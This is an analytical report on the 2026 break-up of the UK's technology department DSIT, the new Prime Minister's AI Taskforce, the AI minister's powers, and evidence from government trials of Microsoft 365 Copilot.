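DSIT also had a mixed record. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, said it had not been an unqualified success. Ball reports that he listed "low morale, perpetual restructuring, leadership questions", slow progress in important areas and too much deference to American technology companies. Freeman had a similar complaint about its priorities, saying the country needed more than "an AI deep-tech department focused on Google".

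Computer Weekly also cites a long run of interim leaders and a lack of support from other departments. In its coverage of the Lords debate, it reports that DSIT had to raise its projections of the carbon footprint of AI data centres by a factor of around 100. Even Dunlop, who thinks the closure was a mistake, accepts that DSIT struggled at first to exert influence across government.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made the most specific criticism, shortly before the closure. Trendall (2026), in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, quotes the committee's finding that delays from the July 2024 reorganisation, together with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung delivery" of the government's plans for digital services. The MPs thought the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre all along. But they considered reversing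 the move mid-parliament unrealistic, and recommended giving GDS more power where it was.

The evidence against DSIT is partly evidence against moving its teams again, because the committee had found that one reorganisation set digital government back. Two years later the same teams went through another, and Burnham did not move GDS to the place the committee preferred.

### The objections

Opposition began before the decision was official. On Saturday 18 July the trade association techUK and the lobby group Startup Coalition published an open letter calling the closure "the wrong change at the wrong time", as The Stack (2026) reported. They said it would slow work on AISI, the Sovereign AI fund, GDS and UKRI, and sent a "terrible signal" to a sector growing at 10 per cent a year. Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Starmer on AI, objected that senior officials would be busy with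 a reorganisation when the government needed them to work on the substance. Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI, expected the reorganisation to distract the departments for a year.

All of these people had reasons to want DSIT to survive, because they had worked with or for it or represented companies that dealt with it. But their point about timing doesn't depend on those interests. A year is a long time in AI policy, and one peer told the Lords that 12 months was "an eternity in AI".

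Universities worried mainly about money. Vivienne Stern, the chief executive of Universities UK, expected "immense pressure" in a business department to shift the research budget towards immediate priorities. Her fear is easy to understand, because DSIT spent about £14 billion a year and the old business department about £4 billion. Adam Tickell, vice-chancellor of the University of Birmingham, feared that universities would become "a small cog" in a large wheel. Andy Westwood, a former ministerial adviser, pointed out that the merger would give the business department more resources for its industrial strategy, which is roughly what Stern feared.

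The scientific establishment was not united in its response to the closure. According to *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, the Russell Group of leading universities thought the new structure could put research at the centre of national ambitions. Paul Nurse, the president of the Royal Society, insisted that science must not become a secondary concern in the new department.

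Dunlop's objection, which is about coordination, bears most directly on AI. DSIT could consider AI alongside computing infrastructure, other new technologies and the government's own digital strategy. After July those subjects were split between three departments, each with a wider brief than DSIT had, and the AI minister worked across two of them, neither of which included GDS. Ben Johnson, a former adviser to several science ministers, made the same point about supply chains, research and regulation, which DSIT had handled together. He thought "just one minister" could not reunite them.

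The government's case is stronger for some functions than for others. Moving online safety to DCMS makes sense because DCMS already dealt with broadcasting and shared oversight of Ofcom, the media and telecoms regulator, with DSIT. DCMS now oversees Ofcom alone. The official case for moving GDS there is much weaker. The fact sheet refers to the "inseparable nature of culture and technology", which barely explains why a culture department should build the website people use to renew a driving licence. GDS also depends on other departments doing as it asks, and Ball describes DCMS as traditionally "a minnow" with little political weight.

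It is also unclear who wanted the break-up. City AM's unnamed sources said the idea began inside the Cabinet Office and that Burnham's team then approved it. Johnson told the paper that "it came from the cabinet secretary", and that officials at the centre of government had resented losing the digital teams in 2024. Number 10 and DSIT refused to comment. This evidence is thin and only partly fits the outcome. The Cabinet Office gained AI strategy and AISI, but it did not get GDS back, if that was what its officials wanted.

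### What it costs

Dunlop, drawing on a 2019 Institute for Government report, writes that a reorganisation can "run up a bill of hundreds of millions of pounds". That bill includes new IT, bringing the salaries of merged teams into line, and a less visible loss of productivity while staff work out whom they answer to and outsiders work out whom to call.

The Chinese article also attributes a much lower figure to the institute, about £15 million in upfront costs for a new or medium-sized merged department, with productivity losses far above that. The two figures are compatible because the lower one covers only the initial cost. Neither is an estimate for DSIT, and splitting a department three ways may not cost the same as merging it whole.

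Even a £300 million bill would be only about 2 per cent of DSIT's yearly budget, but it would be more than half of the £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit. For the AI programmes, the lost time probably matters more than the money.

Moves between departments have repeatedly disrupted science policy. According to 虎嗅网, it joined the trade department in 1995, then moved to a new innovation and universities department in 2007, the business department in 2009, that department's successor in 2016 and DSIT in 2023. The 2026 move, the fifth since 1995, returns it to the business department. Part of Dunlop's complaint is that DSIT had only just recovered from the 2023 move.

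### Disruption and recovery by December 2026

Two weeks after the announcement, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, wrote to the three secretaries of state because ministers had not confirmed which teams were going where. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported that the uncertainty affected thousands of civil servants. Onwurah thought that embedding technology across government "has merit", but worried that important matters would slip in the meantime, and gave the funding cuts at the Jodrell Bank observatory as an example.

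There was no confirmed science minister either. Patrick Vallance, who held the post under Starmer, had left the role. According to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026), a Labour Party account on LinkedIn named Chris McDonald as his successor, but BIST repeatedly declined to confirm the appointment. A digital policy consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October, "while everyone shuffles the deckchairs".

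Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, expected grand plans for digital public services to recede for a while, which she thought "might not be unwelcome" after six years of breathless announcements. She also noted that people who work on technology policy would now have to speak to three times as many officials.

Onwurah had asked for answers by 21 August, but the Science and Technology Committee's page lists a letter from the three secretaries of state dated 8 September. A week later her committee questioned witnesses about the closure, including some from the Institute for Government, the Royal Society and Startup Coalition.

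The split meant that two secretaries of state had to answer a letter sent to one. On 15 July Onwurah had written to DSIT about matters that included changes to a research council's published minutes. By the time Nandy and Reynolds replied jointly on 9 September, the questions belonged to two departments. The summer recess probably accounts for some of the eight weeks.

Other parts of the transfer went faster. By 4 August Susannah Storey, the top official at DCMS, had taken over from her DSIT counterpart as head of the government's digital and data profession, according to Markson's *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession* (2026). In September DCMS had directors general for both halves of GDS and single teams for strategy, analysis and communications covering staff from both old departments. Finance and personnel were still separate. DCMS called the whole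 structure "interim", and the post of chief operating officer for the former DSIT side was vacant.

Some policy work was also behind schedule. In her October letter, Dinenage asked when the government would launch a consultation on digital replicas, AI imitations of a person's face or voice, which it had planned for the summer. The reorganisation may not have caused the delay, but nobody could tell her which minister was responsible, and that probably made it worse.

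In early December, Cat Little had yet to take over as permanent secretary of BIST, which received most of DSIT's budget. The business department that took on science in 2016 needed two years to work normally, according to 虎嗅网. If BIST takes as long, it will not work normally until the summer of 2028, and a general election is due by 2029.

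## The AI Taskforce and the AI minister

Burnham divided DSIT's work among three departments but gave one unit, the AI Taskforce, the job of coordinating the government's AI policy. Three days after the first announcement, the Cabinet Office published a fuller account in a press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), which also named the unit's chair.

The release's opening claim, that AI would be "at the very centre of government" for the first time, is only partly true. In 2023 Sunak appointed the chair of an earlier AI taskforce, who reported directly to him, and Starmer had an AI adviser who did the same. The July 2026 reorganisation was the first to put a unit responsible for AI policy as a whole in the prime minister's own office.

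### What the Taskforce is supposed to do

The Cabinet Office described the Taskforce's "fundamental purpose" as "the direction and implementation of the government's strategy on AI". Directing the strategy means deciding what the government wants from AI and settling disagreements between departments about it. Implementing it is quite a different job, which mostly involves getting departments to act, because they run the services and hold the money.

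The Taskforce also leads on AI adoption across the public sector, including hospitals, schools, police forces and councils as well as the civil service. Many of these bodies do not take instructions from the Cabinet Office. Within the civil service, the Cabinet Office had already advertised, two weeks before Burnham took office, for someone to champion and track AI adoption across departments under a different director general (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*).

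The stated aims are broad: to transform public services and to "unlock growth and prosperity across the country". Burnham added that he wanted AI to drive "good growth in every postcode". The release gives no targets or dates and does not identify the strategy the Taskforce is to carry out. The main programme the Taskforce inherited was Starmer's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Burnham's advisers had reportedly wanted to revise.

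Protection against the dangers of AI was not part of the remit in July. AISI moved to the centre at the same time, but the release mentions it separately, as an existing body changing its home. (The release has AISI going to the OPMC, whereas the fact sheet published two days earlier has it going to the Cabinet Office. Given how blurred the boundary between the two is, this may not matter much.)

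The Taskforce's already wide remit seems to have widened since. In September the government gave it a security adviser. On 12 October *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, described the Taskforce as leading work both to seize AI's potential and to be "resilient to its potential risks". It is sensible for a central AI unit to do this work.

### Staff, money and results

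None of the government's main announcements about the Taskforce includes a staff number or a budget. Two days before the press release, peers used an urgent question on the closure of DSIT to press ministers on AI funding and strategy (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). The release did not answer their questions about funding.

The Budget in November put £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists those purposes but does not mention the Taskforce. Some of the money may reach the Taskforce, but it is not the Taskforce's budget.

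It is also difficult to identify anything the Taskforce itself has produced. In his October statement, Narayan described several pieces of work and named the teams involved. The Government Cyber Unit had used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in government software. AISI was testing the newest models. The National Cyber Security Centre, DCMS and AISI were helping to plan the response to serious incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision. He mentioned the Taskforce only near the end, as the leader of the "wider scheme of work".

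The Taskforce may have done work that the public can't see. A central unit does much of its work in meetings and in advice to ministers, and when it persuades another department to act, that department usually makes the announcement. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge whether the Taskforce is working, and the lack of targets will make this hard later too.

### The people in charge

Patrick Vallance chairs the Taskforce. He was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and became a minister in July 2024. *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce* (Government Technology) reported that his last post, covering science and nuclear energy, ended on 22 July 2026. He had stepped down for personal reasons, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). He returned as chair two days after leaving, in what *Patrick Vallance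 returns as AI taskforce chair* (Saran, 2026) called a rethink on AI.

Vallance returned as chair of the Taskforce but is no longer a minister, since the UK government included him in its list of people who had left the government. As a peer he can speak in the House of Lords, but he does not answer there for the government. When Narayan made his October statement in the Commons, Baroness Twycross, a junior Cabinet Office minister, made it in the Lords. On the day Vallance became chair of the Taskforce, he also became chair of the Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor, a partnership to encourage development between the two cities. The government did not specify how he would divide his time.

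Ollie Ilott, a director general, runs the AI Taskforce day to day. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported his appointment on 10 August, three weeks after the Taskforce was announced. A director general is one rank below a permanent secretary, the official who runs a department.

Ilott has experience of both AI policy and the prime minister's office. He was the founding director of AISI, and before that he led the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. He had also been a researcher at the Institute for Government. In August 2025 he became DSIT's interim director general for AI, responsible for AI opportunities and AISI. His DSIT job later also covered online harms, quantum computing, engineering biology and robotics, according to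 London Tech Week's speaker profile, *Ollie Ilot*. His new job is closer to the centre of power but probably narrower, since online harms has moved to DCMS.

Vallance, Ilott and Narayan all came from DSIT, as did Jade Leung, the Taskforce's security adviser, who had been chief technology officer of AISI. The Taskforce therefore looks a lot like DSIT's AI leadership under a new name and in a better location. This partly answers critics who feared that closing the department would scatter its expertise, because the leaders of AI policy stayed together, although many of the teams they used to work with did not.

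| Person | Role in the Taskforce | Answers to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patrick Vallance | Chair | The prime minister |
| Kanishka Narayan | Minister who leads it | The prime minister, and the heads of his two departments |
| Antonia Romeo | Cabinet secretary, to whom the unit reports | The prime minister |
| Louise Haigh | Minister with whom the unit is based | The prime minister |
| Ollie Ilott | Director general, in day-to-day charge | Romeo and Narayan, going by the July account |
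| Jade Leung | Part-time security adviser since the autumn | Not stated |

The government did not say how many hours Leung would work at the Taskforce. It said she would leave her full-time posts, and her new fellowship in the United States is part-time.

### Whether the Taskforce reports to the prime minister

According to the July press release, the Taskforce reports to Romeo and Narayan, while Vallance, as chair, reports directly to Burnham. Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* describes Vallance's reporting line in the same way. But in October, Narayan told Parliament that the Taskforce was "reporting directly to the Prime Minister". He did not mention Romeo or his own place in the reporting line, and he did not present this as a change.

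The difference affects what happens when a department refuses to cooperate. Suppose the Taskforce wants hospitals to adopt a shared AI tool and the health department objects. Under the July arrangement, Ilott would take the problem to Romeo, who could raise it with the department's top official, or to Narayan, who could raise it with Yvette Cooper, the health secretary. Cooper outranks Narayan and can say no. The matter would reach Burnham only if Romeo, Narayan or Vallance took it to him. If the whole unit reported to the prime minister, Ilott could go to Burnham's office himself, and the health department would know that from the start.

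Reporting to the prime minister also has drawbacks. He has very little time, so a unit that answers only to him can go unsupervised for weeks. Somebody still has to approve its spending, agree its objectives and manage its director general, which the cabinet secretary can do but Burnham realistically can't. The July arrangement is therefore probably better for the daily running of the unit, with Vallance's access kept for the disputes that need it.

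Narayan was most likely abbreviating in October when he said that the Taskforce reports to Burnham, since Vallance, who chairs it, does. The heading in the statement was "The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce", and the government has wanted the Taskforce to be seen as Burnham's since July. Burnham may have changed the reporting lines in the meantime, but a formal change would normally come with an explanation.

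A related problem is that three people have some claim to lead the unit. The Cabinet Office wrote that Narayan "will lead the Taskforce", Civil Service World described Ilott as leading it, and Vallance is the chair. This can work well if Narayan handles politics, Ilott handles staff, and Vallance handles outside relations and access to Burnham, which is roughly how ministers, officials and chairs divide their work elsewhere. But the government has not published such a division, and outsiders cannot tell whose view would prevail if the three disagreed about priorities.

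### The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce

The Cabinet Office cited the Vaccine Taskforce, which chose and bought Covid-19 vaccines for the UK in 2020, as its model for the AI Taskforce. It wrote that the earlier taskforce had shown that "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" could achieve extraordinary results. The comparison is attractive because people of all parties regard the Vaccine Taskforce as one of the few clear successes of the government's response to the pandemic, but it holds only in part.

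Boris Johnson's government put the Vaccine Taskforce in the business department, whose successor is BIST, rather than at the centre of government. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent her career investing in new medicines, chaired it for most of 2020 and reported to Johnson. Her experience supports giving an outside expert a direct line to the prime minister, as Burnham did with Vallance, but not the idea that the unit has to be in the prime minister's office.

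The Vaccine Taskforce also had billions of pounds to spend. Because nobody knew which vaccines would work, it bought several kinds before their trials had finished and accepted that some of the money would be wasted. Having that much money, and permission to lose some of it, made it "empowered" in a concrete sense. The government has not announced a budget for the AI Taskforce.

The AI Taskforce's goal is also harder to measure than the Vaccine Taskforce's. The Vaccine Taskforce had some secondary aims, including building up vaccine manufacturing in Britain, but its main task was to get enough doses of a working vaccine for the population as soon as possible, and doses can be counted. "Transform public services" has no equivalent measure, so two sensible people could look at the same hospital after two years of AI tools and disagree about whether the AI Taskforce had succeeded.

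The AI Taskforce differs most from Bingham's team in the kind of work it has to do. Bingham's team had to make a few very large decisions about what to buy, which a small expert group can do well. The AI Taskforce can buy software, but the benefits depend on thousands of managers, nurses and caseworkers changing how they work, which a contract alone cannot achieve. The comparison would be much stronger if Burnham had given the Taskforce only a job like securing computing power or access to the best models, where the government is a buyer and speed matters.

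The government also overstated Vallance's part in the earlier unit. The release describes him as "best known for his leadership of the Vaccines Taskforce" and credits him with delivering the vaccination programme. Vallance made an important contribution as chief scientific adviser by arguing for the unit and helping to set it up. But Bingham chaired it when it signed its main contracts, and the health service gave the injections. Vallance does know from the inside why the unit worked, which is a better reason for choosing him than the one in the release.

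Another pandemic unit, the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 Taskforce, may be the closer match. It coordinated policy across departments, and Ilott led its strategy team. Like the AI Taskforce, it was at the centre of government and relied on other departments to act. But the pandemic gave departments a strong reason to cooperate, and the AI Taskforce faces no such emergency, at least in its work on public services.

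This is also the second time a British government has used the vaccine model for AI. In 2023 Sunak's government created the Foundation Model Taskforce to research the safety of large AI models. According to the announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, it would have "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. Its initial funding was £100 million, and Hogarth, a technology investor, reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary.

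| | Vaccine Taskforce, 2020 | Foundation Model Taskforce, 2023 | AI Taskforce, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home | Business department | DSIT | OPMC |
| First chair | Kate Bingham (after its first weeks) | Ian Hogarth | Patrick Vallance |
| Chair's line | Prime minister | Prime minister and technology secretary | Prime minister |
| Money | Billions of pounds | £100 million at first | None announced |
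| Main task | Secure vaccines for the population | Research the safety of AI models | Direct AI strategy and spread AI in the public sector |

Hogarth's taskforce became the body now called AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists. It is a good precedent for Burnham in that it shows a British government can bring in outside AI experts and build a lasting institution around them. But it had a narrow remit and its own budget from the start, and in both of the earlier cases a unit with those advantages did well outside the prime minister's office. Burnham has given the new unit a better location, but he has not announced a narrow remit or a separate budget for it.

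### Narayan's career and promotion

Kanishka Narayan was elected Labour MP for the Vale of Glamorgan in 2024. He was born in Bihar, India, and came to Britain as a boy. He went to Eton on a scholarship and then to Oxford and Stanford, worked as a civil servant in the Cabinet Office and became a technology entrepreneur. Shortly after he became a minister in 2025, PoliticsHome noted how closely his background matched the job.

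The two main ranks of British minister below secretary of state are minister of state and, below that, parliamentary under-secretary. In March 2026 Narayan was still a parliamentary under-secretary at DSIT, responsible for AI and online safety, when he answered a question about government agreements with AI companies (Narayan (2026), in *Government Departments*). In July Burnham made him a minister of state and invited him to attend cabinet, less than a year after he first became a minister.

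Stanciuc quotes Narayan as calling the invitation a sign of Burnham's "deep commitment to AI's importance". In July, Narayan put reindustrialising with AI ahead of security. But in an October speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he said Burnham had given him the seat because the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe.

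Kanishka Narayan is the first AI minister to attend cabinet and, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*, the first minister of state to deal only with AI. Feryal Clark had earlier served as Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government, from 2024 to 2025. Narayan gave up responsibility for online safety when he was promoted. Dods, which analyses politics for clients, thought online safety had been less central to his political identity than AI growth and adoption.

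Clark was responsible for AISI, AI regulation, AI opportunities, cyber security, digital public services, digital identity and the Intellectual Property Office, all within one department. In July 2026 Burnham spread those subjects across the Cabinet Office, DCMS and BIST. Narayan has a higher rank than Clark had and attends cabinet, but his formal responsibilities cover less of what an AI minister might want to change. Clark, however, was the most junior kind of minister and needed her secretary of state's support for anything important.

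### What attending cabinet means

Narayan will attend cabinet but is not a member of it. The UK government's list of appointments describes Anneliese Midgley, the chief whip, as "a member of Cabinet" and Bridget Phillipson, the minister for women and equalities, as "a full member", but states only that Narayan "will attend". He attends at Burnham's invitation, which Burnham could withdraw without moving him from his post.

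The difference is probably small in the meeting itself. The cabinet rarely votes, and an attending minister can hear what colleagues plan and object when it affects his subject. This helps AI policy, because ministers often make decisions that affect AI, on energy or schools for example, without having AI in mind.

Five of the ministers on the list attend in this way, three of them ministers of state. Another of the five, Hamish Falconer, has a post much like Narayan's. He handles European and intergovernmental relations jointly for the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office. Burnham seems to use this kind of post for subjects that cross departmental boundaries and that he wants to hear about directly. Narayan's position is unusual, but Burnham did not create this kind of post specifically for AI.

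Liz Kendall already represented AI in the cabinet as technology secretary before July, so the claim that AI gained a place there also needs some qualification. She was a full member who ran her own department, but she had to represent science, telecoms and online safety as well. The new AI minister can give AI all his attention but does not run a department.

### The levers Narayan lacks

Narayan has no department, so he has no budget of his own to negotiate with the Treasury. Acts of Parliament usually give legal powers to "the Secretary of State", and a minister of state uses those powers on a secretary of state's behalf. Narayan will need Haigh's agreement on anything contentious in Cabinet Office business, and Reynolds's on anything contentious in BIST business. If they disagree with each other, he can argue his case but cannot overrule either of them.

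Narayan also has no formal authority in DCMS, where the government's digital teams now work. In his October speech he said he was working "hand in glove" with Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, on new harms from technology. That may well be true, but the cooperation is between a junior colleague and a senior one, and will last only as long as both find it useful.

Narayan and Reynolds share a senior private secretary for AI, who works across both departments, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Oli Tao* profile. A private secretary controls much of what a minister sees, so sharing one should at least stop the two men from working on different versions of the same policy. Some ministers also work across departments. The appointments list places Narayan in the Cabinet Office and BIST, Twycross in the Cabinet Office and DCMS, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra in DCMS and BIST. Each pair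 of the three departments therefore has a minister in common, although Twycross and Lloyd are both parliamentary under-secretaries, and the list does not show whether their joint roles cover AI.

Parliament has adapted to the split. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan at both departments. She asked him about AI safety and about ARIA, a research funding agency, evidently expecting one minister to answer for both. The most useful thing about his post may be that it gives companies, MPs and foreign governments one obvious person to contact, as they had with DSIT, even if he then has to persuade others to act.

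Narayan does have proximity to Burnham, but that depends on how much Burnham cares about AI. By the end of November, Burnham cared enough to announce a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair himself. If Narayan sits on it, he will be able to bring disputes with more senior ministers regularly to the one person who can settle them. The Prime Minister's Office did not name the committee's other members or explain how it would work with the Taskforce.

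### The prime minister's AI adviser

Alongside the Taskforce, the July plan included an AI adviser to the prime minister. Burnham already had one in Jade Leung, whom Starmer had appointed in August 2025. She was then chief technology officer of AISI, and she kept that job alongside the new one. According to the announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, she reported to the prime minister and to the technology secretary, whose post ended with DSIT.

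Leung's appointment was one of several job changes in AI policy in the late summer of 2025, and the same people were changing jobs again a year later. When Leung was appointed, Ilott had just left AISI for his DSIT post, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the institute as in transition.

On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Leung would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. She would become vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) quotes Narayan thanking her for building up AISI, securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, which are areas set aside for data centres.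 The scale of these projects suggests that she had been doing much more than giving advice.

The government promised a new adviser "in due course", but it is unclear whether Burnham has chosen one. Narayan's statement of 12 October and the announcement of 30 November would both have been natural places to mention a successor, and neither does. This is only weak evidence that the post was still empty.

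A long vacancy would matter because the adviser's job differs from Vallance's. Vallance is an experienced scientist and former minister who knows how to get things done in government. Leung had spent years working on advanced AI and its dangers, and could tell a prime minister whether a company's claim about a new model was plausible. She can still do some of this through the Taskforce, but advising the prime minister is no longer her full-time job. One argument for leaving the post empty is that Burnham already has a chair, a minister, a director general and a security adviser to ask about AI, and a fifth person could make it even less clear whose advice counts.

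The choice of a successor is also delicate, because the people who know most about frontier AI tend to have links with the companies that build it. Matt Clifford, an earlier adviser, has since taken a role at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Onwurah described it in her September letter as a global lobbying role. She objected to his staying on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what checks the government had made. The next adviser can expect similar questions, although her complaint was not about Clifford's time in that job.

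Before Burnham spoke to MPs about AI on 30 November, he took advice from AISI and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the risks.

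## AI in the civil service and public services

In July 2026 Burnham's government promised that the Cabinet Office would lead the adoption of AI across the civil service and that the AI Taskforce would lead it across the public sector. The Taskforce has a much larger job. The civil service has roughly half a million staff, and the public sector as a whole employs 6.2 million people, according to *Effective government workforce planning is key*, published that month by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

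The UK government first assigned "public sector AI adoption" to the Cabinet Office as a whole, and two days later the Cabinet Office put the Taskforce in charge of it. Computer Weekly reported that Baroness Smith told the Lords the scale of AI advances called for "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre".

The government set no targets or dates for either promise and allocated no money to them, as with the rest of the Taskforce's remit. It also did not say which service would change first, so patients and benefit claimants could not tell from the plan what would be different for them.

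### The programme Burnham inherited

Starmer's government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Much of the plan, which Matt Clifford wrote, was about computing power, data and skills. For public services, it proposed testing AI in small pilots and expanding the ones that worked. Government Transformation Magazine's *Government launches 'AI Opportunities Action Plan'* listed early uses including planning hospital discharges, doing teachers' paperwork and spotting potholes with cameras.

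i.AI, the government's own team of AI developers, had meanwhile built a set of tools for officials called Humphrey, after the permanent secretary in the sitcom *Yes Minister*. One of them, Consult, sorts thousands of replies to a public consultation into themes. Minute drafts notes of meetings, and Parlex searches past parliamentary debates to help officials guess how MPs will react to a policy. i.AI also made Extract, which turns old paper planning documents into data that councils can use.

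In August 2025 the government described a wider portfolio of projects, the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars. Ten months later the team supporting them reported, in the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), that AI tools had summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service and that an NHS fund for AI diagnostics had supported millions of scans. These figures measure how much the tools were used, not how much probation or diagnosis improved, although GDS said the scanning tools had helped to shorten waits for results.

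The Government Digital Service (GDS) reported that departments could run pilots well enough, but expanding them was slow and took a lot of staff. Teams had trouble showing early on that a project was worth the money, buying what they needed and getting their data into a usable state. Several departments were also doing much the same work in parallel. GDS concluded that central government should solve the shared problems once and back a few large projects instead of many small ones, such as a national AI tutoring programme for schools and the expansion of AI diagnostic tools across the NHS.

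GDS published this on 11 June 2026, eleven days before Starmer resigned. Burnham therefore inherited a programme that had just changed direction.

### The £45 billion estimate

Ministers have usually justified the effort with an estimate from DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025) that fully digitising public services could bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits. That is well above the public sector's existing digital spending, which the review put at over £26 billion a year.

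Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) includes an answer to a peer who asked how analysts had reached the £45 billion estimate. They had added up three kinds of gain, with £36 billion, or four-fifths of the total, coming from automating routine tasks. Some of that automation needs only ordinary software, such as a form that fills itself in from existing records, so the £45 billion isn't an estimate of what AI alone can do.

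The same peer asked what share of the gain was cashable, meaning that a department could cut its budget by that amount. If software saves a caseworker an hour and she uses it to handle another case, the public is better off but the wage bill is the same. Ministers also had to explain why the savings were missing from the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets. Darren Jones, then at the Treasury, replied that the figure was "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). His reply suggests that the Treasury was not counting on the money.

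### Three trials of an AI assistant

The best evidence on whether AI saves officials' time comes from trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. To answer a question, Copilot searches the emails and documents the user has permission to open, then uses what it finds to write a reply with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

The largest trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024, with 20,000 staff in twelve organisations. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. About 80 per cent of licence holders were still using Copilot at the end, and 82 per cent of users said they would not want to go back to working without it.

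The 26 minutes is an average of people's guesses. GDS sent out a survey near the end of the trial and received 7,115 replies. Respondents picked a range for their daily saving, and analysts took the middle of each range, counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. The lowest option was "none or less than 5 minutes", so people couldn't use that question to report that Copilot had slowed them down, and there was no comparison group.

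The Department for Business and Trade (now BIST) tried to fix some of this in its own trial of 1,000 Copilot licences. It gave about 70 per cent of them to volunteers and assigned the rest at random. It asked users to keep a diary for one week in November 2024, recording every task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. About 300 people kept diaries, which gave 1,411 usable entries.

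According to the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), analysts then made two corrections. If someone had thrown away Copilot's output, the time spent on it counted as a loss. So did time on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. The corrections made a large difference:

| Task | Average hours saved, uncorrected | Average hours saved, corrected |
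| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The second correction arguably goes too far, since a task that someone does only because it has become easy may still be worth doing. But the uncorrected numbers are clearly too high, and the GDS survey had no comparable correction.

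The department also watched eleven people at work, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster, in under 13 minutes against almost 42, and produced better summaries. They were slower and less successful at analysing data in Excel. They finished PowerPoint slides sooner but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the people without Copilot scored 5. With so few people in each group, one weak or strong performer could have produced any of these gaps, and the department used these observations only to supplement the diaries.

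The department's Copilot evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in those who had it. Some users said they spent the time on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. The finding is easy to overstate, because the department had not set out to measure productivity and collected little data on it. After handing out 1,000 licences and studying them for months, the department still did not know whether more work was getting done.

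The third trial, at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), had the best design. It ran from October 2024 to March 2025 and covered 3,549 staff in central offices, but none in jobcentres. DWP (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 colleagues without licences, adjusting for differences in grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day, with moderate gains in job satisfaction and in how they rated the quality of their own work.

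DWP acknowledged that licences had gone to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated, that nobody had measured their work beforehand, and that all the results were self-reported. Its 19-minute figure is also hard to compare with GDS's 26 minutes. It seems to be an average over eight routine tasks, because the savings on two of them, searching for information and writing emails, were 26 and 25 minutes.

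| | GDS | Department for Business and Trade | DWP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Main evidence | 7,115 survey replies | About 300 diaries | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| Comparison group | None | A few colleagues | Yes, but not chosen at random |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | Varied by task, from 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 lost | 19 minutes a day |
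| Effect on productivity | Users' opinions | No robust evidence of a gain | Users' opinions |

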